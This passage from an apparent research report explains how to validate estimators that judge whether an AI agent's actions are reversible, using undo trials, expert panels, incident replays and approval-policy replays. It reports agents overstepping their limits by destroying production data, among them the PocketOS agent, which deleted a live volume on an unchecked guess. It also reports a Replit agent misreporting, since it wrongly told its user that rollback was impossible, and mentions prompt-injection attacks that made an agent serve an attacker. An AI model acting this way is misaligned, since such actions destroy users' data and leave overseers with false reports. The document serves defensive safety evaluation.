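In a pending merge, Git has combined the files from two branches but the user has not yet committed the result. Marker files record which branch Git is merging in, so that the next commit will join the two histories. The soft reset restored the branch, the staged changes and the working files, but three marker files were missing. A user who then committed would create an ordinary commit with no link to the other branch, even though the working files looked right.

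The registry entry therefore needs to list a commit as restorable by soft reset only if no merge is pending. Commits that complete a merge should be labeled "not recovered within the stated effort", because only one recovery method has failed. A stronger recoverer might well rebuild the markers, since the merge commit records which branches it joined. The new label keeps such a commit out of the score until someone settles whether it can be undone, whereas the old label would have counted an estimator's flag on it as a false alarm.

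Trials can also show that a label is too strict. The registry classes SQLite's `write_query` tool as irreversible, and the database did commit each tested update immediately, so a later rollback could not cancel it. But when the testers had saved the old value, they could write it back, even after someone had changed a different row. If someone had changed the same row, the reverse update did nothing and the newer value remained. These updates could be reversed only with the saved value, so the label should state whether one exists. The result does not extend to every command the tool can run.

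A third trial confirmed the registry's label for table creation, which is compensable rather than restorable. When an agent creates a SQLite table with automatic numbering, SQLite may also create an internal table to keep count. Deleting the agent's table leaves the internal one behind, empty. The label therefore fits unless the recovery boundary excludes internal tables.

A corrected label should include its date, the routes tried, the software version, the starting state and the recoverer's permissions, so that someone can repeat the trial after an update. Validators can also use settled cases as test questions for experts.

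### What a copy leaves out

Every undo trial is limited to the effects that the tester can observe. Zhuang and colleagues' recovery system, AgentRewind, restores the agent's conversation record and the files in its workspace. It cannot undo network requests or changes at outside services, and the program that scores its main benchmark inspects only the final workspace.

Suppose an agent emails a confidential price list to a supplier and then deletes the local file. Restoring an earlier checkpoint brings back the file, and comparing the workspace with the checkpoint shows no difference, but the supplier still has the prices. The agent may also send the email again, because its restored conversation record ends before the first email was sent.

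Some systems extend the boundary to remote services. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*, combine copies of local files and programs with compensating actions for supported services, such as writing saved rows back to a remote database. A tester with a separate test account could try these actions safely. But nobody can put the following into a disposable copy:

- **Recipients.** A test inbox can receive an email, but it can't forward it to a journalist.
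- **Payment networks.** A mock service can accept every refund, while a real bank may charge a fee or refuse.
- **People who have read something.** Deleting a message does not remove what they learned from it.
- **Physical effects.** Restoring a delivery database does not bring back a parcel or the fuel used to deliver it.

Other people's decisions can also make a recovery incomplete. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that uses outdated calendars to choose a meeting time and sends invitations. Software can restore the assistant to its state before it chose the time, but the guests have already received the invitations and may have rearranged their day.

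Even a change inside the company's own systems can have such effects while it is live. Wang and Qi deployed three edited sets of instructions in their simulated airline service. The edits changed the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation between runs. Restoring the old instructions would stop further changes, but in a real service it would not take back answers that customers had already received.

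These omissions make trials unrepresentative because disclosures, payments and physical effects are among the actions most likely to be irreversible. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, notes that messages and payments often have "no literal undo" because the agent doesn't own them. Local files and databases are easier to copy, and having copies also makes them easier to recover.

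The effect on measured recall can be large. In the invented example, the estimator caught 60 of 80 irreversible actions. Suppose 30 of the 80 destroyed data on systems a tester can copy, and the other 50 sent something to outsiders. If the estimator caught 28 of the 30 and 32 of the 50, its recall in perfect undo trials would be 93%, compared with 75% overall. More trials on the same systems would narrow the confidence interval around 93% without moving the estimate toward 75%. The tester should therefore report how many sampled actions could not be tried in a copy, and keep them in the sample until someone can label them by other means.

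## Using expert panels as the reference

Labels usually have to come from human judgement when nobody can try the action in a copy, as with emails, payments, and actions on systems that no longer exist or cost too much to copy. In the invented example, 50 of the 80 labels that determine recall would come from human judgement.

A panel, meaning a small group of people who know the affected systems and rate each action carefully, is a better source than approval logs. In Anthropic's experiment, people who approved commands as a routine caught only 13.6% of the dangerous ones.

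### Running a panel

Doctors use panels when no single test can settle a diagnosis. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, reviewed 81 medical studies that did so. Of the 63 that gave the panel's size, 47 used two or three members, which Bertens and colleagues consider low for cases that are hard to classify. For reversibility, the procedure has six steps:

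1. Choose people who run the affected systems. If the recovery boundary allows a cloud provider to help, include someone from the provider.
2. Give every member the same form, with the recovery boundary, the three possible answers and a space for the evidence or reason.
3. Show them the information available just before the action, including the command, the state of the system, the backups and the agent's permissions.
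4. Hide the estimator's answer.
5. Collect each member's ratings in writing before anyone discusses them.
6. Let the members discuss their disagreements, and keep both the original and the final ratings.

The limit in step 3 guards against hindsight bias, since people who know that an action ended in disaster tend to judge it irreversible. Later evidence, such as a successful restore, can still correct a label, but the validator should record that correction separately.

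If panel members see the estimator's answer, they may adopt it, which inflates the agreement between the panel and the estimator. Medical researchers call this *incorporation bias*. Even when the score is hidden, members can infer the answer if they receive only flagged actions, or if the logs show which actions the estimator blocked. The validator should remove those log entries and mix flagged and unflagged actions in random order.

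If the estimator's answer is hidden from the panel, the panel may overlook a backup that the estimator found. Two of the 81 medical studies handled this by having the panel decide twice, first without the result of the test under evaluation and then with it. A validator who does the same can count how many labels changed after the panel saw the estimator's answer.

Members influence one another in discussion, so only the ratings from step 5 can show how far they agreed independently. A validator should also have the panel rate some actions again later, without seeing its earlier answers, to check whether its ratings are consistent. Bertens and colleagues found that 83% of the studies left out key details of their panel's methods. *The LEADING guideline* now sets reporting standards for such panels.

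### The review in *Can You Undo It?*

Waghmare and Sufi's review of their own registry lacked most of these safeguards. Sufi alone reviewed a sample of 150 tools. Sufi rated the first nine with explanations, following an AI recommendation for one of them, and then approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for another 139. The remaining two stayed unrated because there was too little evidence about how they work. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower.

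Waghmare and Sufi call this neither accuracy nor independent agreement. The registry and the ratings were both AI-assisted judgements, so neither provided a correct answer against which to measure accuracy. Sufi was also a coauthor and saw most of the suggestions before deciding, so the ratings were not independent. At least one suggestion was plainly wrong, because it classed a browser search tool as having no effect even though the tool has an option to write its output to a file. Other differences came from unsettled assumptions, such as whether outsiders might see a change and who may help with recovery.

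The 51% match rate also depends heavily on the sample, which included every tool in the restorable (R1) and compensable (R2) classes. Only one of the 31 restorable tools kept its class, compared with 28 of the 34 sampled from "no effect" and 30 of the 34 sampled from "irreversible". Weighting each class by its size in the registry raises the match rate to about 74%. The ratings would still change many yes-or-no labels. If only the top class counts as irreversible, the ratings add 35 tools to the sample's irreversible group and remove four, increasing it from 34 to 65.

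Waghmare and Sufi also compared the registry with annotations in which the tools' makers state whether a tool only reads data, whether it can destroy data and whether it interacts with outside systems. A fixed rule translated the annotations into the five classes for 481 of the 536 tools. The translated class differed from the registry's for 118 of these tools (24.5%). It was higher for 85 and lower for 33. Thirteen of the differences were unavoidable because the rule never produces the compensable class.

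Nobody has established which side is right in the 118 differences, so they can't be counted as errors. A panel could use them to decide what to examine first, starting with the ten tools that the registry classes as irreversible but their makers describe as read-only.

### How people rate phone actions

Reversibility is hard to rate even in familiar apps. In *From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2024), 16 trained annotators rated recorded phone actions from screenshots and a short description. Two people rated each action, and a third settled disagreements. The first two chose the same reversibility category for only 55.5% of actions, compared with 95.0% for overall impact.

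Part of the disagreement may come from the five categories: undoing an action could take one step, take several steps, have a time limit, depend on the stage of a process, or require outside help. Two annotators who choose "one step" and "several steps" are counted as disagreeing even though both think the user can undo the action, so a yes-or-no label might produce more agreement. Screenshots also leave out relevant facts, such as whether customer service would restore a deleted account.

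Zhang and colleagues then used the settled labels to score five then-current language models, which matched the labels for 47% to 67% of actions. Trained people matched each other only 55.5% of the time, so scores in that range could reflect poor models, unreliable labels or both.

### What agreement statistics measure

Percentage agreement is misleading when irreversible actions are rare, because two reviewers who label everything reversible agree 100% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

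$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ is the share expected if each reviewer assigned labels at random while keeping the same proportion of each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. *Agent-Initiated Interaction in Phone UI Automation* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.64 between two annotators on a related question, whether a phone agent should consult its user at a given step.

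Kappa also depends on the base rate. Suppose two reviewers work independently, each catching 90% of irreversible actions and mislabelling 1% of reversible ones. Among 10,000 actions with a base rate of 0.8%, each labels about 171 irreversible, but only about 66 of these are the same actions. The reviewers agree on 97.9% of all actions, but they would agree on 96.6% by chance, so kappa is about 0.37. If half the actions were irreversible, the same two reviewers would have a kappa of about 0.80.

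Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction and works with more than two raters and with missing ratings. It can also weight a disagreement between "no effect" and "irreversible" more heavily than one between neighbouring classes, which suits a five-class scale.

None of these statistics can detect a mistake that everyone makes. If every panel member has read that a soft reset undoes a Git commit, they will all label a commit that completes a merge as restorable by soft reset. They will agree perfectly, but the undo trial showed that they would be wrong. Low agreement can have a harmless cause, such as two members making different assumptions about whether the provider may help. Discussion can resolve that difference, but it can't supply a fact that no member knows.

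### How panel errors change measured recall

Small panel errors can greatly lower measured recall. Suppose the base rate *b* is 0.8%, and the estimator has a true recall *R* of 90% and a false alarm rate *F* of 2%. The panel correctly labels *s* = 90% of irreversible actions and mislabels *m* = 1% of reversible ones.

In 10,000 actions, 80 are irreversible and 9,920 are reversible. The panel correctly labels 72 of the 80 irreversible and wrongly adds about 99 of the others, for a total of 171. If the panel and the estimator make their errors independently, the estimator flags 90% of the 72, or about 65, and 2% of the 99, or about two. Measured recall is therefore 67 out of 171, or 39%. The general formula is

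$$R_{\text{measured}}=\frac{b\,s\,R+(1-b)\,m\,F}{b\,s+(1-b)\,m}$$

The ratio is the share of actions that the panel labels irreversible and the estimator also flags, divided by the share that the panel labels irreversible. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) derives the same relation for medical tests.

The false "irreversible" labels distort measured recall because they outnumber the true ones. Irreversible actions that the panel overlooks barely affect it, provided the estimator catches them at the same rate as the rest. With a base rate of 8% and the same error rates, measured recall would be 80%.

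The fix that takes the least work is to have a second panel review only the 171 positive labels and to keep those it also calls irreversible. If the second panel has the same error rates as the first and makes its errors independently of it, this keeps about 65 of the 72 correct labels and only one of the 99 wrong ones.

| | True value | One panel | After the second review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Actions labelled irreversible | 80 | 171 | 66 |
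| Recall | 90% | 39% | 89% |
| False alarm rate | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Precision | 27% | 25% | 22% |

The second review adds 171 ratings to the original 10,000. Measured precision falls slightly because the second panel wrongly judges a few more irreversible actions to be reversible, so the estimator's correct flags on them count as false alarms.

The repair depends on the second panel not repeating the first panel's mistakes. If half of the 99 wrong labels came from a misleading document that both panels trust, about 50 would remain after the second review and measured recall would reach only 52%. The second panel should therefore have different sources, or at least different people.

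Errors that the panel shares with the estimator raise measured recall. Suppose the estimator's developers used the same misleading documentation, so that the estimator flags all 99 actions that the panel mislabels while its overall false alarm rate stays at 2%. Measured recall is then 96%, above the true 90%. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) describes the same pattern, in which independent reference errors usually make a classifier look worse and strongly correlated ones make it look better. Even moderate correlation can have a large effect. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which a correlation of 0.4 raises a test's measured recall from 80% to 96%.

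A validator who knows the panel's error rates could instead correct the result with algebra, as Sherwin does. For rare events, however, the correction is sensitive to small errors in those rates. In the example, it recovers the true recall of 90% if the validator uses the correct mislabelling rate of 1%. A rate of 0.9% gives 79%, and a rate of 1.1% gives 104%, which is impossible.

### Testing the experts on settled cases

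Undo trials can supply cases with known answers, which the validator mixes unmarked into the panel's list to measure the members' errors. Successful recoveries are particularly useful because they test how often members call a reversible action irreversible, the error that most distorts measured recall. But measuring a mislabelling rate near 1% takes many cases. By the rule of three, a member who makes no mistakes on 50 reversible actions could still have an error rate of up to 6%. A short test can therefore identify a poor rater but can't measure the error rate precisely enough for the algebraic correction.

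The mathematician Roger Cooke published a method in 1991 for weighting experts by such tests. For each question, every expert gives three numbers that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Undo trials suit this format well. Experts could estimate how many minutes an engineer will need to restore a certain database from its backups, and the trial would then provide the answer.

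For a well-calibrated expert, about 5% of the true answers fall below the lowest number, 45% between the lowest and the middle, 45% between the middle and the highest, and 5% above the highest. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would depart from these shares at least as much as this expert did:

$$C=P\!\left(\chi^2_3\;\ge\;2N\sum_{i=1}^{4}s_i\ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}\right)$$

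*N* is the number of questions, *p*ᵢ are the four expected shares and *s*ᵢ are the observed shares. The sum measures how far the observed shares are from the expected ones, and χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom, the standard approximation for this kind of comparison.

Suppose Ana and Ben each answer 20 questions. Ana's four ranges contain 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers, exactly as expected, so her calibration score is 1. Ben's contain 2, 7, 7 and 4. Six true answers fall outside his 90% ranges, compared with the two expected for a calibrated expert, and his score is about 0.08.

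Cooke multiplies this score by an information score, which is higher for experts who give narrower ranges. Experts whose calibration falls below a chosen cutoff get no weight. If Ana and Ben both meet the cutoff and their information scores are 1 and 2, Ana gets about 86% of the weight and Ben 14%. Suppose that, for a new deletion, Ana gives a 30% chance that recovery will miss a one-hour deadline and Ben gives 90%. The weighted estimate is about 38%, compared with 60% if they counted equally.

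These weights are relevant only to the extent that the questions used to set them resemble the ones the panel must judge. For example, a good record on database restores is little evidence that someone can judge whether a bank will reverse a payment.

### Estimating errors without known answers

*Dawid and Skene's model*, from 1979, estimates each rater's error rates from the ratings alone. It assumes that every action has a true label that nobody sees, and that each rater has a fixed chance of giving each answer for each true label. The calculation goes back and forth between labels and error rates:

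1. Start with the majority vote on each action as a provisional label.
2. Treat these labels as true, and calculate the base rate and each rater's error rates.
3. Use those rates to calculate the probability that each action is irreversible.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the results stop changing.

For yes-or-no labels, step 3 multiplies the odds given by the base rate by a factor for each vote:

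$$\frac{P(\text{irreversible}\mid\text{votes})}{P(\text{reversible}\mid\text{votes})}=\frac{b}{1-b}\prod_{j\,\text{says yes}}\frac{s_j}{m_j}\prod_{j\,\text{says no}}\frac{1-s_j}{1-m_j}$$

If three raters have the same error rates as before, each catches 90% of irreversible actions and mislabels 1% of reversible ones. Each "yes" vote multiplies the odds that an action is irreversible by 90, and each "no" vote divides them by about 10. With a base rate of 0.8%, one "yes" and two "no" votes give a 0.7% chance of irreversibility. Two "yes" votes and one "no" give 87%, and three "yes" votes give 99.98%.

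Multiplying the factors is valid only if the raters' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. If all three repeat one document, their votes count as one, and the chance is 42%, not 99.98%. The model can't detect this from the votes on that action, and it may assign the three high accuracy because they agree so often.

*The Hui and Walter model* estimates the accuracy of two tests without a trusted reference. Veterinary researchers use it for blood tests, as in *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations*. For reversibility, the two tests could be the estimator and the panel, and the two populations could be the actions of a coding agent and those of a customer-service agent. The chance that both tests call an action irreversible is

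$$P(\text{both yes})=b\,s\,R+(1-b)\,m\,F$$

and similar formulas give the chances of the other three combinations. The four chances add up to 1, so each population provides three independent numbers, or six in total. There are also six unknowns: the recall and false alarm rate of each test, and the base rate in each population. With as many equations as unknowns, a validator can usually solve for all of them.

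The method assumes that the base rates differ between the populations, that each test is equally accurate in both, and that the tests are conditionally independent. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* explains that conditional independence means one test's result gives no further information about the other's once the true status is known.

The requirement of equal accuracy is doubtful for reversibility. Estimator B in the simulation example had a recall of about 24% at a company where most irreversible actions were emails and 73% at one where few were. Independence is doubtful too. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that it often fails because tests work in similar ways, and an estimator and a panel may well rely on the same documentation. If they always gave the same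 answer, right or wrong, the model would fit the data perfectly with both of their error rates estimated as zero.

An imperfect model may still be better than none. In simulations, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming independence biased the estimates but was still much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth.

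### Language models as panel members

Language models make large panels affordable. Suppose a person earning $60 an hour needs ten minutes to rate an action, while a model reads 20,000 tokens per action at $5 per million. Each rating then costs $10 from a person and 10 cents from a model, so rating 10,000 actions costs $100,000 with one person or $1,000 with one model.

Extra models add less information than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 human annotators. On the main dataset, the models' errors overlapped so much that the nine provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with a predicted 99.99% for independent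 judges. Combining the models' answers with Dawid and Skene's model or accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of an independent panel.

Stronger models don't necessarily make more independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses to a prompt. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

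Using models from different developers may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer. But in Hossain and colleagues' tests, leading models from different developers shared about as many errors as three versions of Gemini did. Adding five small open-weight models to six leading ones raised the panel's effective size from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

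Neither experiment tested judgements of reversibility, where shared errors could be more or less common. The greater risk for validation is that the model panel shares errors with the estimator, which may itself be a language model, like the judge in Claude Code. If both rely on a wrong statement in a tool's documentation, measured recall can be too high, as in the 96% example. A validator can check for this by giving both of them cases already settled by undo trials and counting how many they both get wrong.

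Some researchers keep model ratings apart from human ones. Kang and colleagues treat model-drafted reversibility annotations as provisional, and POLAR does not use them until someone promotes them. *Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026), which used models to annotate records of agents' tool use, does not count any AI output as independent human validation.

A sensible compromise is to have models rate every action and have people review all the actions rated irreversible, all the disagreements, and a random sample of the actions that every model rated reversible. Without that sample, people would never review an irreversible action that every model had rated reversible.

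### What a panel can establish

A panel can establish that an action is irreversible if the reason doesn't depend on which recovery methods its members know, as with the supplier who has read the salary list. If the only reason is that no member knows how to restore the data, the action's reversibility stays unresolved, even when the panel is unanimous. For the PocketOS deletion, one engineer from Railway would probably have helped a panel more than additional PocketOS engineers.

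A panel's "reversible" labels are also provisional until someone carries out the recovery. Where a copy is possible, the validator can run undo trials on a random sample of the panel's labels and measure how often they are wrong. That error rate doesn't carry over to emails and payments, so recall on those actions should be reported separately. In the invented example, it would be 32 of 50 (64%), well below the 93% from undo trials. The 64% is correct only if the panel labelled those 50 actions correctly and missed no others.

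## Replaying past incidents

Past incidents include emails, payments and other actions that nobody can try in a copy, and their damage is already done. In an *incident replay*, a validator gives the estimator only the information available just before a past harmful action and records its answer. The replay has seven steps:

1. Freeze the estimator, including its threshold, prompt and registry, and note the date of the newest data in any part of it.
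2. Write the inclusion rule before anyone sees a score. One possible rule is every reported deletion by an AI agent after that date for which a source gives the command.
3. Check each report against the most detailed source available.
4. Rebuild the situation just before the action, using only information that existed then.
5. Pair each incident with similar harmless actions, called controls.
6. Run the estimator on incidents and controls in random order.
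7. Report recall, the false alarm rate and every miss, one by one.

The date in step 1 matters because a language model's training data may include reports that the PocketOS agent deleted live data if the model was trained after April 2026. A web search during the replay can also reveal the outcome, as can a registry entry that someone added because of the incident.

The rule in step 2 stops the validator from explaining misses away. Suppose the estimator flags 40 of 50 incidents. If the validator then drops five of the ten misses as poorly documented, recall rises from 80% to 89%.

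News reports need checking because many contain errors. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt reported agent incidents offline to test whether the reported cause produces the harm. Of the 253 incidents they collected, 76 needed a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model's name. Two conflicted with their own sources, and seven remained unconfirmed. Some reports leave little to check, such as TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*, which bases its account of Claude Code allegedly deleting 48,218 files on a Reddit post that has since disappeared.

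Whoever reconstructs a past incident knows how it ended and can easily include hints about the outcome. Wang and colleagues tie each element of a reconstructed incident to a sentence in the report, fill gaps with neutral defaults, and avoid suggestive tool names like `delete_prod_db`. Defaults are riskier when testing a reversibility estimator, because the missing detail may be whether a backup existed. The validator can run the estimator with each plausible value of the missing detail. If the estimate changes, the report has too little detail to score the estimator as right or wrong on that incident.

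For each miss, the validator should report the estimator's score, the fact it lacked or misread, and whether it could have found that fact. For example, an estimator without access to backup settings needs that access, while one that had the settings but didn't use them needs a different model or prompt.

### The PocketOS deletion

The PocketOS agent deleted the volume on 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The company's founder, Crane, published the agent's explanation in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had not checked whether production used the same volume or read Railway's documentation. This explanation cannot go into the replay, because the agent wrote it after the deletion, but it helps identify the facts an estimator would have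 needed.

| Fact | Where an estimator could have looked on 24 April | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| The volume held live data | Railway's settings for the volume | The loss would be serious |
| An API deletion took effect at once | Railway's API documentation, which called the deletion permanent | The customer could not cancel it |
| The customer's backups were in the same volume | Railway's documentation, which said that wiping a volume deletes all backups | Those backups would not help |
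| Railway kept its own backups offsite | Possibly only Railway's staff | Railway could restore the data |

Even a customer who asked might not have learned the last fact. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) described making the same API call by hand on 13 April and deleting the wrong volume. When antjanlaban asked whether Railway had its own backup, an employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. An estimator with access to all the documentation and this reply would have had good reason to call the PocketOS deletion irreversible.

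The label then changed within two days, although some news reports lagged behind.

| Date | Report | Label it would support if Railway may help |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April | Crane writes that the newest recoverable backup is three months old and that, after more than 30 hours, Railway cannot say whether it can recover the rest | Not recovered within the stated effort |
| 26 April | Crane posts that Railway has restored the data | Recovered |
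| 28 April | The Indian Express' *'No warning, no confirmation'* still reports a partial restore with significant gaps | Not recovered within the stated effort (out of date) |
| 29 April | Railway's chief executive confirms the recovery to ABC News | Recovered |

Leib (2026) reports for ABC News, in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, that both companies confirmed that the data had been restored. Abdelwahab writes that the customer got all its data back, and that the API call had only made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard. A validator who relied on Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* would have recorded the data from the months since the last backup as permanently lost. Validators should therefore wait some weeks before labelling an incident and search for follow-up reports.

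The final label still depends on the recovery boundary, meaning who may help and how long they have. If only PocketOS staff may act, there was no way to undo the deletion, and flagging it as irreversible would be correct. If Railway may help and has a week, the deletion was reversible and the same flag is a false alarm.

A 24-hour boundary is harder to apply. Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive speaking to Crane, so a fast enough route existed. But Crane says he publicly alerted the chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion and still had no answer more than 30 hours later. It is debatable whether an ordinary customer could have used that route, so this label is best left unresolved.

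It is better to score a well-reasoned but mistaken flag as a false alarm, even if that seems unfair, and to record that the estimator probably had no access to the deciding fact. If the validator excuses answers that were reasonable at the time, the replay measures the quality of the estimator's reasoning instead of how often it is right.

PocketOS's recovery was not unusual. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes two other well-known deletions after which the data was recovered. In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a production database and told its user that a rollback was impossible, but the platform's rollback restored the data. In February 2026, a coding agent deleted the database of DataTalks.Club along with its automated snapshots, and Amazon's support staff restored it a day later from an internal copy.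 *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 incidents and exploits involving agents and files. Among those whose reports made recoverability clear, 40% involved unrecoverable loss (total in 23%, partial in 17%). A validator who labels every recorded incident irreversible will therefore mislabel many of them.

### Two later cases

In a later case at Railway, docrocket-mad reported in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* that a database command had deleted all the tables in a company's production database. The customer cited Railway's account of the PocketOS recovery and asked for the same help. The accepted answer on the forum was that Railway's safeguards covered deleting a volume, but not a command run inside a working database. The customer had saved the database's files and was trying to rebuild the data from its log of recent changes.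 The thread ends before the outcome is known, so the label is "not recovered within the stated effort".

The thread mentions no AI agent, so a rule limited to agent incidents would exclude this case, even though an agent could send the same command. If an estimator's developers had added "Railway can restore deleted data" to its registry after the PocketOS incident, the estimator would probably have allowed the command.

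The other case is the Swedish television series *The Challenge Sverige*. In autumn 2026, Tom's Hardware repeated a newspaper's claim that an AI agent had deleted the finished season (*Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*). The broadcaster investigated and blamed human error, and Wang and colleagues count this as one of the two incidents that conflicted with their sources. Digital Trends reported that the backup system had failed but the raw footage survived, so the producers could edit the season again (*A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*). The premiere moved from 22 November to 2027.

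A new edit is compensation because it replaces the lost version without restoring it. But neither article gives the command or the state of the backups before the deletion, so an estimator would have no input to assess. The inclusion rule in step 2 would therefore exclude the case, regardless of who deleted the files.

### Matched controls

An estimator that flags every action gets perfect recall in a replay that contains only incidents. Controls, like the reversible twins in a simulation, test whether the estimator also flags reversible actions. The most informative controls differ from the incident in a single fact.

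Wang and colleagues built controls like this for the Replit deletion. In their incident version, a program's automated tests use the production database, so running the tests wipes 1,206 records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database, so the same command does no harm. Before running any agent, they required that a deliberately reckless script wipe the records in the incident version but not in the control.

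When these pairs were used to test agents, across 108 replications of 96 incidents, five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of incident sessions and at most 1% of control sessions. A validator could use the same pairs to test an estimator by stopping both versions just before the command and running the estimator on each. The five models did not reproduce the harm in 51 of the 108 replications in the main runs, but a validator can still use those replications by giving the estimator the action from the report.

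A control can also change whether a working backup existed. Kaya and colleagues ran 22 scripted mistakes on four database systems, with and without the minimum backup that each system's documentation describes. Restoring from that backup undid every loss of the rows they were tracking, which is good evidence that a control with such a backup is reversible. But when the mistake had created a new administrator account on MySQL or MariaDB, the account survived the restore, so that mistake can't serve as a harmless control.

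Drug safety researchers have tested their methods in a similar way. The Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership, an American research programme, assembled pairs of drugs and harms. In 165 of them, the positive controls, the drug is thought to cause the harm, and in the other 234, the negative controls, it is thought not to. Researchers then measured how well methods for finding side effects in health records separated the two groups. Hauben, Aronson and Ferner later found evidence that some of the negative controls were mislabelled. Controls in an incident replay can also be mislabelled, so a sample of them should be checked with undo trials.

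### From matched cases to precision

Suppose a replay has 50 incidents, all truly irreversible, and 50 reversible controls. The estimator flags 40 incidents and one control, so its recall is 80% and its false alarm rate is 2%. Of its 41 flags, 40 are right, or 98%, but only because half of the cases are incidents. Precision in ordinary use also depends on the base rate *b*:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{b\,R}{b\,R+(1-b)\,F}=\frac{0.008\times 0.80}{0.008\times 0.80+0.992\times 0.02}\approx 0.24$$

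Here *R* is recall and *F* is the false alarm rate. In 10,000 actions, the estimator would flag 64 irreversible ones and about 198 reversible ones, so 24% of its flags would be right.

Fifty controls are far too few to support this figure. With one false alarm in 50 controls, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate is 0.05% to about 11%. Precision could then be between 6% and 93%, even if recall and the base rate are correct. With 50 false alarms in 2,500 controls, the range for precision would narrow to between 20% and 30%. Controls are much easier to find than incidents, so a replay can include many controls for each incident.

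The formula also requires the false alarm rate for all reversible actions, which matched controls would overstate because they are deliberately hard cases. Suppose 200 of the 9,920 reversible actions are deletions like the controls, and the estimator wrongly flags 30% of these but only 0.2% of the rest. It would then raise about 79 false alarms, and its precision would be 45%. A validator who applied the 30% rate to every reversible action would expect nearly 3,000 false alarms and a precision of 2%. The report should therefore give separate false alarm rates for the matched controls and for a random sample of ordinary reversible actions.

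### A replay of 2,158 recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded benchmark runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rather than real incidents, to work out where several approval policies would have paused the agent for a person's approval. The agent did ordinary tasks in 1,209 runs. The other 949 also included an attempt to make it serve an attacker, which succeeded in 47 runs.

To score a policy, Waghmare and Sufi had to know which action in a run carried out the attack. They could tie 29 of the 47 successful attacks to a single action and left out the other 18. The table gives their results for those 29 attacks and for the ordinary runs.

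| Policy | Attack actions paused, of 29 | Approval requests in ordinary runs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask according to whether an action reads or writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Treat web visits as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

The session guard is the sequence-aware part of their reversibility classifier. Once an agent has read data, the guard treats any action that could send data outside as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. Its advantage of 11 actions over the read/write policy comes entirely from counting a web visit as a possible disclosure, as the last row shows.

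The guard paused all 29 actions that Waghmare and Sufi could identify, but this result leaves out 18 of the 47 successful attacks. Across all 47, the share paused could be as low as 62% if the guard missed all 18, or as high as 100% if it caught them all. The corresponding range for the read/write policy is 38% to 77%. Because these ranges overlap, the results do not prove that the guard does better across all 47, though it probably does.

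The 18 are also unlikely to resemble the 29, because Waghmare and Sufi could identify an action if it had a recognisable destination or was the only candidate in its run, and so left out the less clear-cut attacks. A policy that judges one action at a time may do worse on these. Even if the 29 were a random sample, zero misses in 29 would be consistent with a miss rate of up to about 10%.

Scoring whole runs would keep all 47 attacks, since a policy would get credit for pausing anywhere in the run. But a high detection rate on attacked runs would mean little, because the guard pauses in most runs anyway. Of the 770 ordinary runs in which the agent originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without an approval request, so the guard would "detect" an attack in 85% of them.

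The replay also cannot show what would have happened after a pause. It continues through the recorded actions, whereas a real agent might have stopped or tried something else. The benchmark's label records whether the attack succeeded, not whether anyone could undo it, so 29 out of 29 does not measure recall for irreversible actions.

### How incidents come to be recorded

A harmful action usually enters an incident database only after someone notices it, connects it to an AI agent and makes it public. Incidents are more likely to become public when recovery fails, since a company that quickly restores its files has little reason to publicize the loss. Smaller collections have similar gaps. For example, Anthropic's set of 52 real dangerous actions includes only those that a person noticed.

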